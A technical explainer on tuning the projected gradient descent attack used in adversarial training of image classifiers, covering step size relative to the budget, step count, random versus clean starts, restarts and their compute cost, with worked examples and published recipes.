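# Setting the step count, step size and restarts of the PGD attack used in adversarial training

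## What the training attack does and which settings control it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to see. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and changing each value by at most 8 can be enough to defeat an ordinary classifier completely. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models that resist such changes, includes one ordinarily trained network for comparison. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that is the usual test bed in this field, the network classifies 94.78% of test images correctly without an attack and 0.0% under attack. Larger models are no safer by default. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP, OpenAI's widely used image-and-text model. Changes of at most 4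 levels reduced its accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection from 76.6% to zero.

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. At every training step, an attack alters the current batch of images to worsen the current model's predictions, and the model then learns from the altered images with their correct labels. The protection is partial, and it lowers accuracy on unattacked images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench and found a mean robust accuracy (on attacked images) of 53.44%. Their mean clean accuracy (on unattacked images) was 87.49%, about 7.6 points below that of ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design.

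The attack used in adversarial training is usually projected gradient descent (PGD). Whoever trains the model has to choose the number of steps, the step size, the starting point, and whether to rerun the attack from new starting points.

### The objective

Ordinary training lowers a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a model with weights θ gives a poor answer for input x with correct label y. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

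Adversarial training lowers a different quantity, the worst loss that an attacker could cause. This needs a limit on the attacker, the budget ε. Most work measures the budget in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate (one colour value of one pixel). The permitted changes δ then fill a box around the image, reaching ε in each direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

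$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization, in brackets, is the attack. It holds the model fixed and searches the box for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower this worst loss, averaged over the data. The formula is appealing because if even the worst point in an image's box has a small loss, no permitted change to that image fools the model.

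The guarantee depends on finding the worst point, and nobody can do that exactly for a network of realistic size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8 levels leaves up to 17 choices for each. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the exact problem is NP-hard. Training therefore uses an approximate search, and all the settings discussed here control that search.

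### One step and many steps

The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every coordinate by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This would find the worst point if the loss were a straight slope across the box. When the loss curves, the gradient at the clean image says little about the far corners. PGD takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

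$$\delta_{k+1} = \operatorname{Proj}\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves the result back inside the budget if the step has left it. For the ℓ∞ box, Proj clips each coordinate to the range [−ε, ε]. Implementations usually also clip the image itself to the valid range of colour values. PGD-K means PGD with K such steps. The method is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which is equivalent to ascending the loss.

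Because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, each step moves a coordinate by α whether its gradient is tiny or large. Mądry and colleagues said they used the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose. It also makes the attack's reach easy to work out, since no coordinate can move farther than Kα, the total travel, in K steps.

In a toy example, an image has two pixels with values 120 and 200, and the attack has a budget of 8 levels per pixel and a step size of 2. Within that budget, the loss is L = 3 + 0.2δ₁ + 0.02δ₁δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to the two pixels. Its gradient is (0.2 + 0.02δ₂, 0.02δ₁). The random start is (−1, −7), so the attack begins from pixel values 119 and 193 with a loss of 2.94.

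| Step | Change before | Gradient | Signs | After the step | After projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −7) | (0.06, −0.02) | (+, −) | (1, −9) | (1, −8) | 3.04 |
| 2 | (1, −8) | (0.04, 0.02) | (+, +) | (3, −6) | (3, −6) | 3.24 |

In the first step the second pixel overshoots the budget, and clipping brings it back to −8. In the second step its gradient has changed sign because the first pixel has moved, so the second pixel reverses direction. The highest loss in the box is 5.88, at the corner (8, 8), and the attack needs nine steps to reach it. After seven steps it is at (8, 4), with a loss of 5.24. FGSM from the clean image would stop at (8, 0), with a loss of 4.60, because the second pixel's gradient is zero at the clean image. Real losses are far less regular, but the step count, step size and starting point interact in the same way.

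### The training loop

*Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) presents PGD training as a short algorithm. The version below adds restarts and marks the four settings.

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    repeat R times:                        # RESTARTS: R runs in all, usually 1
        δ = random point in [-ε, ε]        # START: δ = 0 would be the clean image
        repeat K times:                    # STEP COUNT
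            g = gradient of L(θ, x+δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ = δ + α · sign(g)            # STEP SIZE
            δ = clip(δ, -ε, ε)             # projection into the budget
        for each image, keep δ if its loss is the highest so far
    θ = θ - learning rate · gradient of L(θ, x + kept δ, y) with respect to θ
```

The weights stay fixed while the attack runs and change once when it ends. The attack on the next batch therefore starts over against a slightly different model. With R = 1, there is only one run, so there is nothing to compare. Mądry and colleagues trained this way. They saw no benefit in several runs per batch, because each image gets a new random start every time it reappears in training.

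The last line of the loop treats the kept δ as a constant and takes an ordinary gradient at the attacked image, without differentiating through the K steps of the attack. This needs some justification, because the quantity to be lowered is the worst loss in the box, and the update does not account for how the worst point moves when the weights change.

Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. If a single change δ* maximizes the loss within the box, the gradient of the worst loss with respect to the weights θ is the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held fixed. The worst change may shift as the weights change, but this shift can be ignored because moving δ* slightly within the box does not increase the loss to first order. Only the direct effect of the weights on the loss remains.

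The theorem assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the weights and, more importantly, that the attack finds the exact maximum. PGD often doesn't find it, and can't prove that it has when it does, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily throughout training. The assumption of an exact maximum does suggest a reason to use a stronger training attack, since a search that ends nearer the true maximum should give an update nearer the correct one. Much of what follows is about how far that reasoning holds in practice.

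### What the attack costs

Training compute can be measured in gradient passes, each consisting of one forward and one backward pass through the model. Ordinary training uses one gradient pass per batch. PGD training with K attack steps uses K for the attack and one for the weight update, so it takes about K + 1 times as much compute. That is about twice as much for one step, eight times for seven steps and eleven times for ten.

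Restarts multiply the attack's gradient passes but not the one that updates the weights. With R runs of K steps each, a batch takes RK + 1 gradient passes, plus a forward pass per run to compare the end points. Five runs of ten steps take 51 gradient passes per batch, against 11 for one run. Changing the step size or the starting point adds no computation by itself, so it makes sense to get both right before adding steps.

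For large models, the extra compute determines whether adversarial training is done at all. Wang and colleagues say it is usually five to ten times the compute of ordinary training, and that this is why earlier attempts to make CLIP robust only fine-tuned an already trained model.

### The training attack and the evaluation attack

PGD is used both to train a robust model and to evaluate it. The training attack makes the examples that the model learns from, and it has to be fast because it runs on every batch. The evaluation attack tests the finished model. It can use much more computation because it runs only once over the test set. Gowal and colleagues trained with 10 steps but tested with several attacks in sequence, each of 100 or 200 steps with 5 or 10 restarts.

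Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used to measure it, so a figure means little unless the attack is named. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of images correctly under the 7-step attack used in its training and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. RobustBench lists the same model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with automatic settings. Their model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, scored 93.2% under one run of 40 steps and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps each.

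Those gaps are modest, but gradient masking (also called gradient obfuscation) can cause much larger ones. Under gradient masking, the model's gradients don't reliably guide the attack to damaging changes, so the model looks robust even though such changes exist within the budget. For instance, the loss may be nearly flat around the image, or so jagged that the sign of the gradient at one point doesn't help predict the loss a short distance away. PGD then fails to find a damaging change.

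Training can produce this state unintentionally. Each update lowers the loss at the point the attack found, and that loss can fall either because the model becomes correct throughout the box or because the attack becomes worse at finding the points where the model is wrong. The update doesn't distinguish between the two. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network with one-step FGSM, its accuracy was 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD.

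Evaluation that relies only on gradients has the same weakness. One defence on RobustBench had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another run of a gradient attack and 30 runs of Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients, lowered this to 7.40%.

### Recipes in use

Published settings have changed little since 2018, when Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Two years later Gowal and colleagues used 10 steps of the same size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) also used 10 steps of 2/255 for the model that ranks first on RobustBench, with 73.71%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached about 75% under AutoAttack with 10 steps, following the setup of *Better Diffusion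 Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), where the step is 2/255. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses 10 steps, each a quarter of the budget.

So robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by some 30 points while the training attack gained three steps. Over the same period, models grew, training became much longer, and researchers added tens or hundreds of millions of generated images to the 50,000 real ones. This shows how much robust accuracy can improve with little change to the attack settings. It does not prove that the settings are unimportant, since nobody varied them alone across these papers.

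ImageNet recipes vary more. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, used 30 steps of 1 level each, with a budget of 16 levels. Their attack was targeted, meaning it pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. It started from the clean image one time in five and from a random point otherwise. Wang and colleagues used only two to four steps to train their version of CLIP on web-scale data.

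The recipe of Wu and colleagues uses TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its attack maximizes the difference between the model's outputs on the clean and altered images, whereas standard PGD training maximizes the loss on the correct label. In the implementation from *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attack code, the TRADES attack starts from the clean image plus slight noise, about a quarter of one colour level, rather than from a random point in the box. The TRADES weight update also passes both versions of the image through the model, which adds one gradient pass.

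In the table, the numerator of each fraction of 255 is a number of colour levels. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is on a scale from 0 to 1, so it equals about 76 levels. Every recipe runs the attack once per batch.

| Recipe | Data | Budget ε | Steps K | Step size α | Total travel Kα | Kα ÷ ε | Gradient passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 41 |
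| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7 | 2/255 | 14/255 | 1.75 | 8 |
| Xie and Yuille | ImageNet | 16/255 | 30 | 1/255 | 30/255 | 1.88 | 31 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 | 20/255 | 2.5 | 11 |
| Wu and colleagues (TRADES) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 | 20/255 | 2.5 | 12 |
| *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (PGD version) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 | 20/255 | 2.5 | 11 |

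## Setting the step size relative to the budget

The step size α has to be chosen together with the budget ε and the step count K. A step of 2 colour levels is large for a budget of 2 and small for a budget of 16. Whether ten such steps are enough depends on how the total travel Kα compares with the distance the attack has to cover within ε.

### How much travel an attack needs

An attack that starts from the clean image begins at the centre of the ℓ∞ box, so a total travel of ε can take any coordinate to either face. A random start may place a coordinate beside one face when the loss rises towards the other. The coordinate then needs a total travel of at least 2ε to cross the full width of the box.

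The shortfall is easy to work out if the sign of the gradient stays constant. Suppose the loss rises towards +ε. A coordinate that starts at u stops short of the face if u + Kα is less than ε. Since u is uniform over a range of width 2ε, the share of coordinates that stop short is

$$1 - \frac{K\alpha}{2\epsilon} \qquad \text{when } K\alpha < 2\epsilon,$$

and zero otherwise. The 7-step CIFAR-10 recipe of Mądry and colleagues travels 14 levels across a box 16 wide, so one eighth of the coordinates stop short, by 2 levels at most. Their MNIST recipe travels 0.4 across a width of 0.6, so one third stop short, some by as much as 0.2. The later ten-step CIFAR-10 recipes travel 20 levels and leave no coordinate short.

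In practice, gradients change sign during an attack, and each reversal uses up some of the total distance the steps can cover. A total of 2ε is therefore the minimum, and a somewhat larger one is useful.

This arithmetic applies only to sign steps. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared sign steps with steps proportional to the raw gradient on a robust CIFAR-10 model, with a budget of 8/255 and the step size tuned separately for each. After seven steps, sign steps had moved 86.9% of pixel values to the limit of the budget, against 59.1% for raw-gradient steps, which left many values almost unchanged. Sign steps also made the attack somewhat stronger, cutting accuracy to 43.19% rather than 44.54%. Raw-gradient steps are harder to tune as well, because the gradients are so small that the search had to cover step sizes from 1 to at least 30,000, compared with 0.2ε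 to 2ε for sign steps.

However, an attack can work well without bringing nearly every pixel value to a face. Yang and colleagues also tried an attack that adds up raw gradients without clipping the running total, and clips only the copy it feeds to the model. This brought only 70.6% of pixel values to a face but cut accuracy to 42.88%, slightly below the figure for sign steps.

### Common rules

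Some rules set the step size to a fixed fraction of the budget ε, most often a quarter. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used ε/4 with 20 steps for both training and evaluation on small clothing images, and found that the loss levelled off before the last step. Other rules divide a fixed total distance by the number of steps K. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) used 2ε/K for its ten-step training attack.

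The table gives the share of coordinates that stop short under each rule, from a random start and with a constant gradient sign.

| Step size | Total travel | K = 5 | K = 7 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | Kε/10 | 75% | 65% | 50% | 0% |
| ε/4 | Kε/4 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ε/K | ε | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2ε/K | 2ε | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.5ε/K | 2.5ε | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

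With K = 10 steps, ε/4 and 2.5ε/K give the same step size. For other values of K they differ, because a fixed step of ε/4 makes the total distance the attack can move proportional to K, whereas 2.5ε/K keeps it at 2.5ε.

### Steps that are too small

If the number of steps times the step size is too small, the attack computes all its gradients near its starting point and leaves much of the budget unused. It can even be weaker than FGSM, which uses the whole budget in one step.

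Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, encountered this when they attacked a small neural network that classifies network traffic records as benign or hostile. They had rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1. Their PGD attack took ten steps, and they averaged the model's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower average means a stronger attack. The two middle columns follow from their settings, assuming the attack starts from the unaltered record.

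| Attack | Step size | Total travel | Budgets out of reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 8 of 10 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.1 | 6 of 10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.2 | 3 of 10 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | ε | ε | none | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.5 | none | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.0 | none | 0.674 |

PGD outperforms FGSM only once its steps add up to enough distance to cover every budget tested. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the weakness of small steps to how they normalised the data, and they count ten steps of 0.01 as covering a budget of 0.30, but those steps cover only 0.1. A simpler explanation is that the small steps don't add up to enough distance, which would apply equally to images.

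Published evaluations seem to have made the same mistake fairly often. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches for the best attack on a given defence. The attacks it chose lowered measured robust accuracy by 5.5 points on average, and by up to 17.3, compared with the best of four standard attacks at their library settings. They typically used a step size of 0.1 instead of the default 1/40, and at least 60 steps instead of 40.

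The steps in a training recipe can also be too small to cover the budget. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) lists settings for training in the ℓ2 norm, which measures the overall (Euclidean) length of the change. For CIFAR-10, the budget is 0.5 and the attack takes 7 steps of 0.1, which is more than enough to reach the full budget from the clean image. For a subset of ImageNet, the budget is 3.5, but the steps are the same. Unless the table contains a misprint, that attack can move only 0.7, a fifth of the budget. From a clean start, training would never include the larger changes that the model was supposed to resist.

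### Steps that are too large

Once α reaches 2ε, every step moves every coordinate to a face of the box, so the attack visits only corners. This is harmless when the worst point is a corner. In the earlier two-pixel example, the attack reaches that corner in two steps of 16 levels but needs nine steps of 2 levels.

The worst value of a coordinate can also lie inside the box. Suppose that the budget is 8, the loss is highest when one coordinate has changed by +3, and the attack starts that coordinate at −6. With steps of 2, the coordinate reaches 2 and then alternates between 2 and 4, always within one level of the peak. With steps of 8, it ends up alternating between 0 and 8, and with steps of 16, between −8 and 8. Once the coordinate is alternating, more steps of the same size don't bring it any closer to the peak.

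A whole image can get stuck in the same way. PGD is deterministic after its starting point, so an attack that returns to an earlier point repeats the same moves forever. An exact return is more likely than it sounds, because once a coordinate has touched a face, it can only take values a whole number of steps from a face. With a step of ε/4, there are nine such values.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, measured how often PGD cycles when evaluating robust models. They attacked 12 models from RobustBench with steps of ε/4, allowed 1,000 steps per image, and stopped as soon as a point recurred. For images that resisted the attack, the median number of steps before stopping was between 33 and 88 on eight of the models. On two others, the median image ran all 1,000 steps without repeating a point. All the cycles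 they saw lay on the boundary of the box. Stopping early saved up to 96% of the steps without changing the measured robust accuracy.

Doldo and colleagues kept the step size at ε/4, so their experiment shows that cycling is common at an ordinary step size, but not that larger steps make it worse. The result also has limited relevance to training, since an attack of 7 or 10 steps usually ends before the whole image starts to cycle, although individual coordinates may well be going back and forth by then.

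### Step-size sweeps for evaluation attacks

Most experiments that vary α attack a model that is already trained. The broadest is in Croce and Hein (2020), *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, which introduced FAB, an attack that has no step size. For a fair comparison, Croce and Hein tuned PGD by running 150 steps on several models with step sizes of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75. On average, ε/10 worked best in the ℓ∞ norm and ε/4 in the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute changes, ε/2 worked best, with an attack that changed only a small share of the coordinates at each step.

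Copying the ε/10 step size into a short training attack would be a mistake. Ten steps of ε/10 move a coordinate at most ε, so from a random start, half the coordinates cannot reach the edge of the box they are moving toward. The sweep did not test for this problem because it used 150 steps, which let all six candidate step sizes cross the box; even ε/75 gives a total travel of 2ε.

Even for long attacks, the step size that works best on average can be a poor choice for a particular model. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 defence whose outputs were so large that the gradients vanished numerically, and PGD left accuracy at 90.2% with a step of either ε/10 or ε/2. After they scaled the outputs down, PGD reduced accuracy to 12.9% with a step of ε/10 and to 2.5% with a step of ε/2. A different attack, FAB, reduced accuracy to 0.3%.

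In a smaller sweep, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tried 20, 40 and 60 steps with step sizes of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. A step size of 0.01, about a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, worked best across the step counts. In a further comparison, however, 0.01 was less effective than 0.007 against the paper's own model. The ranking of step sizes therefore varies between models, but the best values in these ℓ∞ sweeps mostly lie between a tenth and a half of the budget.

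### Attacks that change their own step size

It makes sense to start with large steps, which explore the box quickly, and end with small ones, which refine the result. Auto-PGD (APGD), from Croce and Hein (2020), *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, does this automatically and is part of AutoAttack.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the box. It then reviews its progress at checkpoints that come closer together as the attack goes on. In a run of 100 steps, they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

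- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also goes back to the point with the highest loss so far. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move, which smooths the path. With a budget of 8 levels, the step size starts at 16 levels. If APGD halves it at every checkpoint, it reaches the 2 levels of the usual training recipes only after iteration 57.

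APGD improves only modestly on a well-chosen fixed step. Croce and Hein compared it on 43 models with six versions of PGD, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, with or without the smoothing. With the usual cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The models' robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best single version of PGD, which used ε/4 with smoothing. APGD lost mainly on models with gradient masking, where the extreme step of 2ε worked best.

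Doldo and colleagues dispute even this advantage. They found that PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 was the stronger attack on five of seven CIFAR models, by 7 to 11 points on four of them. Gaps that wide are hard to reconcile with the near-tie across 43 models, and may come from a difference in how the two teams set up the attack. Either way, the results give little reason to expect much from replacing a sensible fixed step.

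APGD's rule is also awkward for training. In a ten-step attack, the checkpoints would fall after steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so most decisions would be based on a single step. The shortest attack in the original comparison of step sizes had 25 steps.

Another remedy for cycling is to randomise the step. *WITCHCRAFT* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws a separate step size for each pixel value at every step, uniformly between 0 and 2a, so the average is a. This breaks up the fixed grid of values that makes cycles possible and needs no extra gradient passes. Against the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, 20 random steps lowered robust accuracy to 45.92%, compared with 47.04% for 20 ordinary steps. With 100 steps, the difference shrank to 0.09 points. On MNIST, it stayed at 0.8 to 0.9 points, even with 500 steps. Chiang and colleagues suggest using random steps in training,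 where attacks are short, but tested them only on models that were already trained.

### Evidence from training

Controlled comparisons of step sizes in multi-step training appear scarce. The clearest one uses two steps. In it, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They evaluated each model using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, and averaged over five training runs.

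| Start of the training attack | Step size | Total travel | Coordinates that stop short | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ε/2 | ε | 50% | 45.06% |
| Random | ε | 2ε | 0% | 48.07% |
| Clean image | ε/2 | ε | 0% | 48.43% |

The results closely match the calculation of how far the attack can travel (step count times step size). Training with a random start and too little travel lowers the model's robust accuracy by 3 points. Doubling the step size or starting from the middle of the box recovers those points, and the two fixes differ by no more than the variation between runs.

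It is unclear how far this carries over to 7 or 10 steps, because the shortfall there is usually much smaller. The standard 7-step recipe leaves an eighth of the coordinates short instead of half, so a larger step would probably gain less than 3 points. For one-step training, Wong and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255, slightly more than the budget.

Other training experiments vary the step size but don't establish which value is best. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (2023) varies up to nine settings, including α, with attacks of 1 to 20 steps, but tries only 0.01 and 0.001 for α. Two values a factor of ten apart aren't enough to identify the best step size, and 20 steps of 0.001 move a pixel value by only about 5 levels.

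*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) chose each step of a ten-step attack by line search, which shortens the step until the loss rises by enough. This lowered the accuracy of an ordinary PGD-trained model by a further 1.2 points, but it took more computation because each trial step needs at least one more forward pass.

Yang and colleagues report much larger gains from training with their unclipped raw-gradient attack. In ten-step training of one network, robust accuracy rose from 38.15% with PGD to 47.16% with their attack. But they evaluated the models only with ten-step PGD, which can miss gradient masking. Their PGD-trained model also looks unusually weak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached 50.04% with ten-step PGD training, under a much stronger evaluation attack. The networks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but part of Yang and colleagues'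 gain may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

### Resetting the step size when the step count changes

The following procedure is for ℓ∞ attacks with three or more steps. It combines the arithmetic of how far the steps can travel with the sweeps on already trained models. No published training experiment has tested the whole procedure.

1. **Find the smallest acceptable step.** This is 2ε/K from a random start and ε/K from the clean image.
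2. **Add slack for reversals.** From a random start, 2.5ε/K is a reasonable first choice. At ten steps it gives the familiar ε/4.
3. **Stop shrinking the step at about ε/10.** In a long attack, 2.5ε/K becomes tiny, and the 150-step sweep favoured ε/10 over smaller values.
4. **Try the neighbours.** Freeze the current model, take a few batches, and run the K-step attack with half the chosen step, the step itself and double the step, from the same starting points. Keep the one that gives the highest average loss. Repeat this later in training, because the best step may change with the model.

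With a budget of 8 levels and a random start, the first three steps of the procedure give a step size of about 4 levels for K = 5, 2.9 for K = 7, 2 for K = 10, 1 for K = 20 and 0.8 for K = 40. The step size can be a fraction of a level because the attack works with real numbers. The fourth step takes little compute, at 3K gradient passes per batch, but it only measures the strength of the attack. A higher loss on a frozen model doesn't guarantee a more robust model after training.

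Resetting α also matters when measuring the effect of K. If a trainer goes from ten steps to five and leaves the step size at 2 levels, the total travel falls from 20 levels to 10, and three eighths of the coordinates can no longer reach the far face. Any loss of robustness could then come from the shorter travel or from the fewer gradient computations. Raising the step size to 4 levels keeps the travel at 20 and isolates the effect of the step count.

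## Choosing the starting point and deciding whether to restart

The starting point affects how far the attack may have to travel (up to ε from the clean image, up to 2ε from a random point) and which part of the box a short attack can search. Attacks used in training have started from the clean image, a uniform random point, a random mixture of the two, or the change δ left over from an earlier batch or epoch. None of these adds a gradient pass, but storing δ takes memory. The table assumes CIFAR-10 images, four bytes per colour value and batches of 128.

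| Start | What the trainer has to keep | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | Nothing | None |
| Uniform random point | Nothing | None |
| Mixture of the two | Nothing | None |
| Change from the previous batch | One change per position in the batch | 1.6 MB |
| Change from the previous epoch | One change per training image | 614 MB |

### Clean, random and mixed starts

An attack that starts from the clean image is deterministic, so when an image returns in the next epoch, its perturbation differs only because the model's weights or the image's crop have changed. A random start gives the model more varied adversarial examples to train on.

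With some losses, the attack can't start at the clean image. The attack in TRADES maximizes the difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. This difference has its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so the gradient there is also zero and a sign step would leave the image unchanged. TRADES therefore adds slight noise first.

For ordinary PGD training with more than one step, starting from the clean image or from a random point seems to make little difference once the steps can cover enough distance. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step experiment, the two starts gave nearly equal robustness when each had a suitable step size. In one-step training, however, Wong and colleagues measured 0.00% robust accuracy with the clean start and 44.01% with random starts. The clean start failed because the model learned to resist only the narrow set of changes that one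 step from the clean image produces.

Xie and Yuille mixed clean and random starts on ImageNet, starting one attack in five from the clean image. Their attack can move each coordinate 30 levels in a box 32 levels wide. If the gradient sign stays constant, 6.25% of coordinates stop short of the box's edge from a random start, and none do from the clean image. Mixing lowers the overall share to 5%, which is too small a change to justify the mixture. Xie and Yuille used the same mixture for all their models, so their results don't show whether it helps.

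### Where different starts end up

Restarts would be valuable if runs from different starts reached very different losses, because a single run would then often miss the worst point. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, using both ordinarily trained and adversarially trained networks. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the box until each run's loss levelled off.

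The final losses for each image clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. The end points were far apart, typically about as far as two random points in the box, which is about 41% of the box's diagonal. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points, so they were separate maxima. The box contains many maxima of similar height, so it makes little difference which one the attack finds.

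Ten images are a small sample, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima may exist. But if none of 100,000 random starts reached one, it is unlikely that more than about 3 in 100,000 would. Five or even fifty restarts per image would almost never find such a maximum, so the chance that one exists is a weak reason to restart during training.

Similar losses can still lead to different predictions. A difference of less than 1 can decide whether a prediction is right, but the plots of the final losses run up to 160 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10 because ordinary networks reach very high losses under attack. Running the attack 20 times instead of once lowered the MNIST model's measured accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so some images do lie close enough to the threshold between right and wrong predictions for restarts to matter. The runs in the study also continued until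 the loss levelled off, so a training attack that stops after seven steps may leave more variation between starts.

### What restarts cost in training

Mądry and colleagues observed that restarts within a batch bring no benefit when each image gets a new random start in every epoch, but they gave no figures. Restarts still differ slightly from new starts in later epochs. With five runs per batch, the model trains only on the worst of five points, whereas with one run in each of five epochs it trains on all five, including the milder ones. If the runs' final losses follow a normal distribution, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above, so restarts gain little when the losses cluster closely.

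Five runs of ten steps take 51 gradient passes per update instead of the 11 needed for one run, or about 4.6 times the compute. The compute used for 100 epochs with one run is therefore enough for fewer than 22 epochs with five. Each image would then get about 108 starts instead of 100, but the model would get only about a fifth as many weight updates.

A trainer could keep the total at about 11 passes by replacing one run of ten steps with two runs of five. Each run would then need steps twice as long to cover the same distance, and would have half as many chances to correct its direction.

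### When restarts might still help

A search that ends well below the true maximum can give a misleading weight update, as *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out. Restarts could reduce this risk when the result depends strongly on the starting point.

Restarts can help when gradients are masked, since another start may give the attack a usable gradient. *ME-Net* (2019) presents a defence that randomly masks parts of the image, and more restarts lowered its measured robust accuracy by a few points. The paper raises the possibility that restarts during training could help by matching the training conditions to the test.

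When several points in the box tie for the highest loss, training on one of them can raise the loss at another. Suppose that points A and B tie in this way, and that the model has two weights. The loss gradient with respect to the weights is (1, −2) at A and (1, 2) at B. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary update based on A changes the weights by (−0.1, 0.2). To first order, this lowers the loss at A by 0.5 but raises the loss at B by 0.3, so the worst loss in the box also rises. Changing the weights by (−0.1, 0) would have lowered both losses by 0.1.

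*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* shows that this can happen at any learning rate, which contradicts a corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem. Ordinary restarts don't fix the problem, because they keep only the most damaging run. The paper's method looks for an update that lowers the loss at several damaging points together. On CIFAR-10, this made robustness rise faster early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization. PGD training still worked better for networks with the common combination of ReLU activations and batch normalization.

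In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried the same method on text classifiers. On a set of film reviews, models trained with it had 61.07% accuracy under one word-substitution attack, compared with 26.70% after PGD training. But PGD training reached 64.45% when they added only the component of the method that rescales the gradients. This component made the models so overconfident that the attacks could no longer find a useful direction, and most of the apparent robustness disappeared when Raina and colleagues corrected the confidence. The gain is therefore weak evidence for the value of using several maxima.

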